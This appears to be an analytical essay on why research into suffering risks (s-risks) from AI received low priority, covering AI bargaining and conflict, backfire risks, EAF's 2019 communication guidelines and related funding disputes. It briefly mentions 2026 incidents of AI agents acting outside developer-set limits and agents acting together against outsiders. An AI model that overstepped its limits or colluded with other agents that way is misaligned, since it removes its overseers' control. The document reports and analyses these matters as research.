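The old definition of s-risks made the agenda hard to assess. Another reader imagined humanity settling many planets, each much like Earth today, which would have counted as an s-risk even though many people might consider it an acceptable future. The reader could not tell where the boundary lay or how much the concern about s-risks was shaping the research. EAF adopted its newer definition soon afterwards.

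Even people who accept that conflict could cause enormous suffering may expect capable AI systems to avoid it. In the online discussion *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, one participant pointed out that work on conflict is useful only if some kinds of intelligent system would avoid conflict and others wouldn't, so that people could choose to build the first kind. Others replied that rational systems can fail to reach a deal, partly because they may first have to agree on a method of bargaining, and each method favours a different side. The formal models support this reply, but they can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen.

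The discovery of emergent misalignment since the 2020 review is more reason to take the possibility of malicious AI seriously, but it is weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would behave.

80,000 Hours gives doubts about the likelihood of these risks as a reason for the low ranking, so those doubts clearly influenced it. Whether they are justified is much less certain, because neither side can reliably estimate the probability.

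### Whether alignment has to come first

The field may also have given this work low priority because developers must solve alignment before they can teach an AI to bargain well. A developer who cannot control an AI's goals seems unlikely to control how it responds to threats. An aligned AI can help work out how to bargain, and research on bargaining may be wasted if alignment fails.

Little published evidence shows that this reasoning shaped the field's priorities. The 80,000 Hours profile of s-risks does not mention it. The Alignment Newsletter comes closest when it says that technical research can more easily address an indifferent AI, but it does not address the order in which researchers must do the work.

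Gloor argues that alignment researchers can help reduce s-risks without first solving alignment. Predicting the distant future in detail is nearly impossible, but agents tend to keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. People who influence the goals of the first powerful AI systems may therefore have a lasting effect on the future.

He suggests several ways to do this:

- **Keep designs away from the worst failures.** An AI's design should not be so close to one that would cause outcomes worse than extinction that a small error could turn it into that design. This principle is called *hyperexistential separation*.
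- **Limit what early systems think about.** Developers could train them to reason only about the near future, or prevent them from modelling distant superintelligences.
- **Avoid dangerous motives.** Malevolence is one example. A powerful AI that pursues its goals single-mindedly and has little to lose may also be dangerous.
- **Reduce the scope for conflict.** If several powerful systems are likely to emerge, people could try to make them similar and well coordinated.

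Someone who expects alignment to fail can still work on these measures, because some misaligned systems are much more dangerous than others. But the measures require developers to influence particular traits of an AI they cannot fully control. Results from inoculation prompting suggest that this is partly possible in current models, though a trait suppressed this way can return when a prompt resembles the training instructions.

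Alignment may also be insufficient, because two AI systems that faithfully serve rival governments could still fight. In its appeal for funds, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) argues that even aligned AI systems need to cooperate well with agents that have different values. Part of its case depends on a more complicated idea, which is controversial. This is that people today should consider the values of agents they will never meet, because their own decisions are evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do.

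Gloor concedes that it may be too early to design useful safeguards, because nobody knows how transformative AI will work. He thinks alignment researchers are best placed to notice when such work becomes practical. The people who first worked on s-risks did so because of their moral views, and most had not specialised in how AI systems are built and trained. If Gloor is right, this could also help explain why the field is small.

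The supply of suitable people may have mattered as much as money. At the end of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation had been unable to give out $600,000 from its grant fund, partly because it had failed to hire a grant analyst.

### Interventions that could backfire

Even people who consider s-risks important may be unsure whether a given project would reduce them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical Analysis of Purported Risks and Disasters*, makes the general point that measures against one risk can increase another, so people should consider risks together. DiGiovanni identifies two ways an attempt to reduce conflict could backfire. An AI that demands less becomes easier to exploit, and one that demands more is more likely to end up in conflict.

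Both dangers appear in the earlier game of Chicken. If both sides stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one side locks in a demand, it gets 55 and the other gets 45. If both lock in, they fight and get 40 each. Suppose 30% of rivals lock in.

An AI trained to be conciliatory always stays flexible, so it never fights, and its average payoff is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 45 = 48.5. But once rivals learn that it always gives way, they all have a reason to lock in, and its payoff drops to 45. If its rivals also care less about suffering than it does, a larger share of resources then goes to less compassionate systems. An AI trained to stand firm has an average payoff of 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40 = 50.5, but it fights 30% of its rivals.

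SPIs are attractive partly because they avoid both dangers, as long as the prospect of an SPI doesn't lead anyone to demand more.

General alignment work may also make some s-risks more likely, because it could replace harmless failures with near misses. Suppose this work raises the chance of alignment succeeding from 50% to 60%, but doubles the share of failures that are near misses from 1% to 2%. The chance of a near miss then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%.

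In the online discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, one participant thought that teaching an AI human values was risky for this kind of reason. Another thought that preventing extinction would make humanity more likely to eventually reflect carefully on its values, which could reduce suffering. The second participant also warned that people who have built careers in AI safety, including themselves, are probably biased towards believing their work does good.

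Gloor thinks the overall effect of alignment work matters less than this debate suggests. AI companies would try to align their systems even if researchers motivated by effective altruism stopped. He expects measures aimed directly at s-risks to have larger effects, so the community could support both kinds of work and still reduce s-risks overall.

When it is unclear whether a measure will help or harm, research can do more good than immediate action. Suppose an intervention has a 60% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 40% chance of causing 10 units. Acting now prevents 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. If research could reveal which will happen, people could act only in the good case and prevent 6 units on average. Waiting would still be better unless there was more than a two-thirds chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime.

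This calculation helps explain the "strategic readiness" programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers planned to combine near-term scenarios of AI progress with models of what different interventions would do. In its 2025 review, the center included its own work on personas and SPIs among the interventions that might make things worse. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to understand the subject well before trying to achieve anything substantial.

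The fear of backfiring therefore explains why s-risk researchers spend so much time deciding whether to act. There is less evidence that it kept other people out of the field. Work to prevent extinction also has uncertain long-term effects, so uncertainty explains the lower priority of s-risks only if people consider it worse for s-risk work.

### The 2019 communication guidelines

S-risk researchers also restricted how they discussed their views in public. Vollmer and colleagues first wrote EAF's guidelines on this in March 2019, fearing that some readers might conclude that causing human extinction would be good.

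They identified three beliefs that are especially dangerous in combination:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. People should always do whatever they personally calculate to be best, even if most others disagree and it violates ordinary moral rules.
3. People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

EAF already discouraged the second belief, and the guidelines describe the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so EAF asked writers to promote the first belief less. The guidelines add that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail and might increase suffering. Any association with violence would also make donors and people working on AI alignment lose trust in s-risk researchers.

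EAF encouraged writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without saying how the future could be bad overall. If they did discuss that, they should include some of the best opposing arguments, even where academic norms don't require it. They should also put graphic descriptions of suffering in context. Authors could share more sensitive texts privately among researchers.

Beckstead (2019), who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote a companion document for people on the other side of the debate, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. Its endorsers included 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom and MacAskill.

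| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | People focused on reducing suffering | Organisations writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| Main request | Promote pessimism about the future less, and include opposing arguments | Acknowledge that humanity could survive and still face a terrible future |
| On s-risks | Emphasise practical ways to reduce them | Mention ways to reduce them, where the writer finds this helpful and the audience is receptive |
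| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Beckstead lists conflict between AGI systems as one way the future could go wrong. The document also asks writers to state when their argument assumes that future lives will be good on average, or that creating many happy generations is very valuable.

EAF presented the two documents as a cooperative exchange that would get s-risks more serious consideration. When it discussed them in its plans for 2020, one reader replied that the exchange looked unequal. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally already think astronomical suffering is bad, so they give up little by mentioning it, while EAF was asking its supporters to cite arguments against their own moral views. EAF answered that both documents recommend moral uncertainty and honest disagreement, that balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective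 altruism, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The reader then conceded that the exchange might be fair.

*Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (Knutsson, 2019) gives a much more critical account. Knutsson had worked at the Foundational Research Institute and was studying for a doctorate in philosophy at Stockholm University. He received both documents in July 2019, the same month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF its $1 million grant. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators.

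Knutsson saw the guidelines as an attempt to suppress pessimistic views of the future. He quotes a message in which Stefan Torges, then co-director of EAF, wrote that the group would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". But Torges expected both sides to benefit, because more widely read authors were starting to take EAF's concerns into account. EAF had already commented on material by 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

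According to Knutsson, EAF staff also gave him the impression that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper challenges moral views that imply the future has enormous expected value. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue the matter.

Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy and EAF whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its public description of the grant. EAF declined to answer, as he records in *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019). He acknowledges lacking conclusive evidence for some of his claims and does not accuse EAF's staff of bad intentions. At least one reader with some sympathy for his wider concern found his essay unconvincing.

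The documents support part of each account. EAF asked people, including academics it did not employ, to promote a philosophical position less, and the guidelines remained private for months. EAF also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and named Open Philanthropy's grant as an example, but this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines. Beckstead's guidelines also asked influential organisations to say more about s-risks, which is hard to reconcile with a simple attempt to suppress discussion of them.

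The guidelines don't explain well why s-risks had a low priority in the first place. EAF reports that people focused on s-risks and people focused on extinction collaborated little before 2018, a year before the guidelines were written. The guidelines may have affected the priority of s-risks later, in either direction. Less public advocacy may have left fewer people convinced that suffering deserves priority, while better relations with other longtermists may have brought s-risk research more money and collaborators.

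### Distress and private research

EAF shared nine internal articles and working papers with people at its workshops in 2019, but fell short of its goals for producing finished written research. Vollmer and colleagues claim that circulating texts privately had raised awareness of s-risks. But private circulation could reach only people the group already knew how to contact, and everyone else had less evidence with which to judge whether s-risks deserved their attention.

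The subject may also put people off. Althaus and Gloor thought that working on vast suffering every day could be demoralising. People who try to prevent a remote catastrophe can never finish the job, may have nothing to show for it if they succeed, and know they might be making the catastrophe more likely.

This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many people avoid working on s-risks for these reasons. Interviewing researchers who considered it and then chose something else would be a good start.

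In the online discussion *Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell*, one participant offers a more general explanation, that people are complacent about anything that doesn't immediately affect them or their loved ones. This may explain why the public ignores s-risks, but it is less convincing for longtermists, who already devote their careers to other remote dangers.

### Absorption into other work

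Some research that began with s-risks now continues under other names, such as cooperative AI and multi-agent safety. Clifton's research agenda made this easier from the start. When a reader asked whether focusing on s-risks led to different technical goals, Clifton replied that it changed which topics came first, but that the agenda favoured directions that people with other priorities would also find valuable.

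According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 appeal, its former summer fellows joined Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. In its plans for 2025, the Center wrote that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community.

The documents therefore show that other research areas absorbed work on these risks, so the field may give them higher priority than it appears to. But researchers with other motives may never study what an AI does after a target refuses its threat.

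### Attention in 2026

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, may have drawn researchers and donors towards more immediate problems. No source examined for this section tests this hypothesis.

The incidents came too late to be the original cause of the low priority and could at most have kept it low. The Alignment Newsletter recommended other work to most of its readers in 2020, and 80,000 Hours counted fewer than 50 people in the field well before 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not obviously changed direction, since its research in the first half of 2026 was still on model personas and SPIs.

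The incidents could also have had the opposite effect, because agents that act together against outsiders make research on interactions between AI systems look more urgent. Comparing grants, job openings and researchers' choice of topics before and after the incidents would show which effect was larger.
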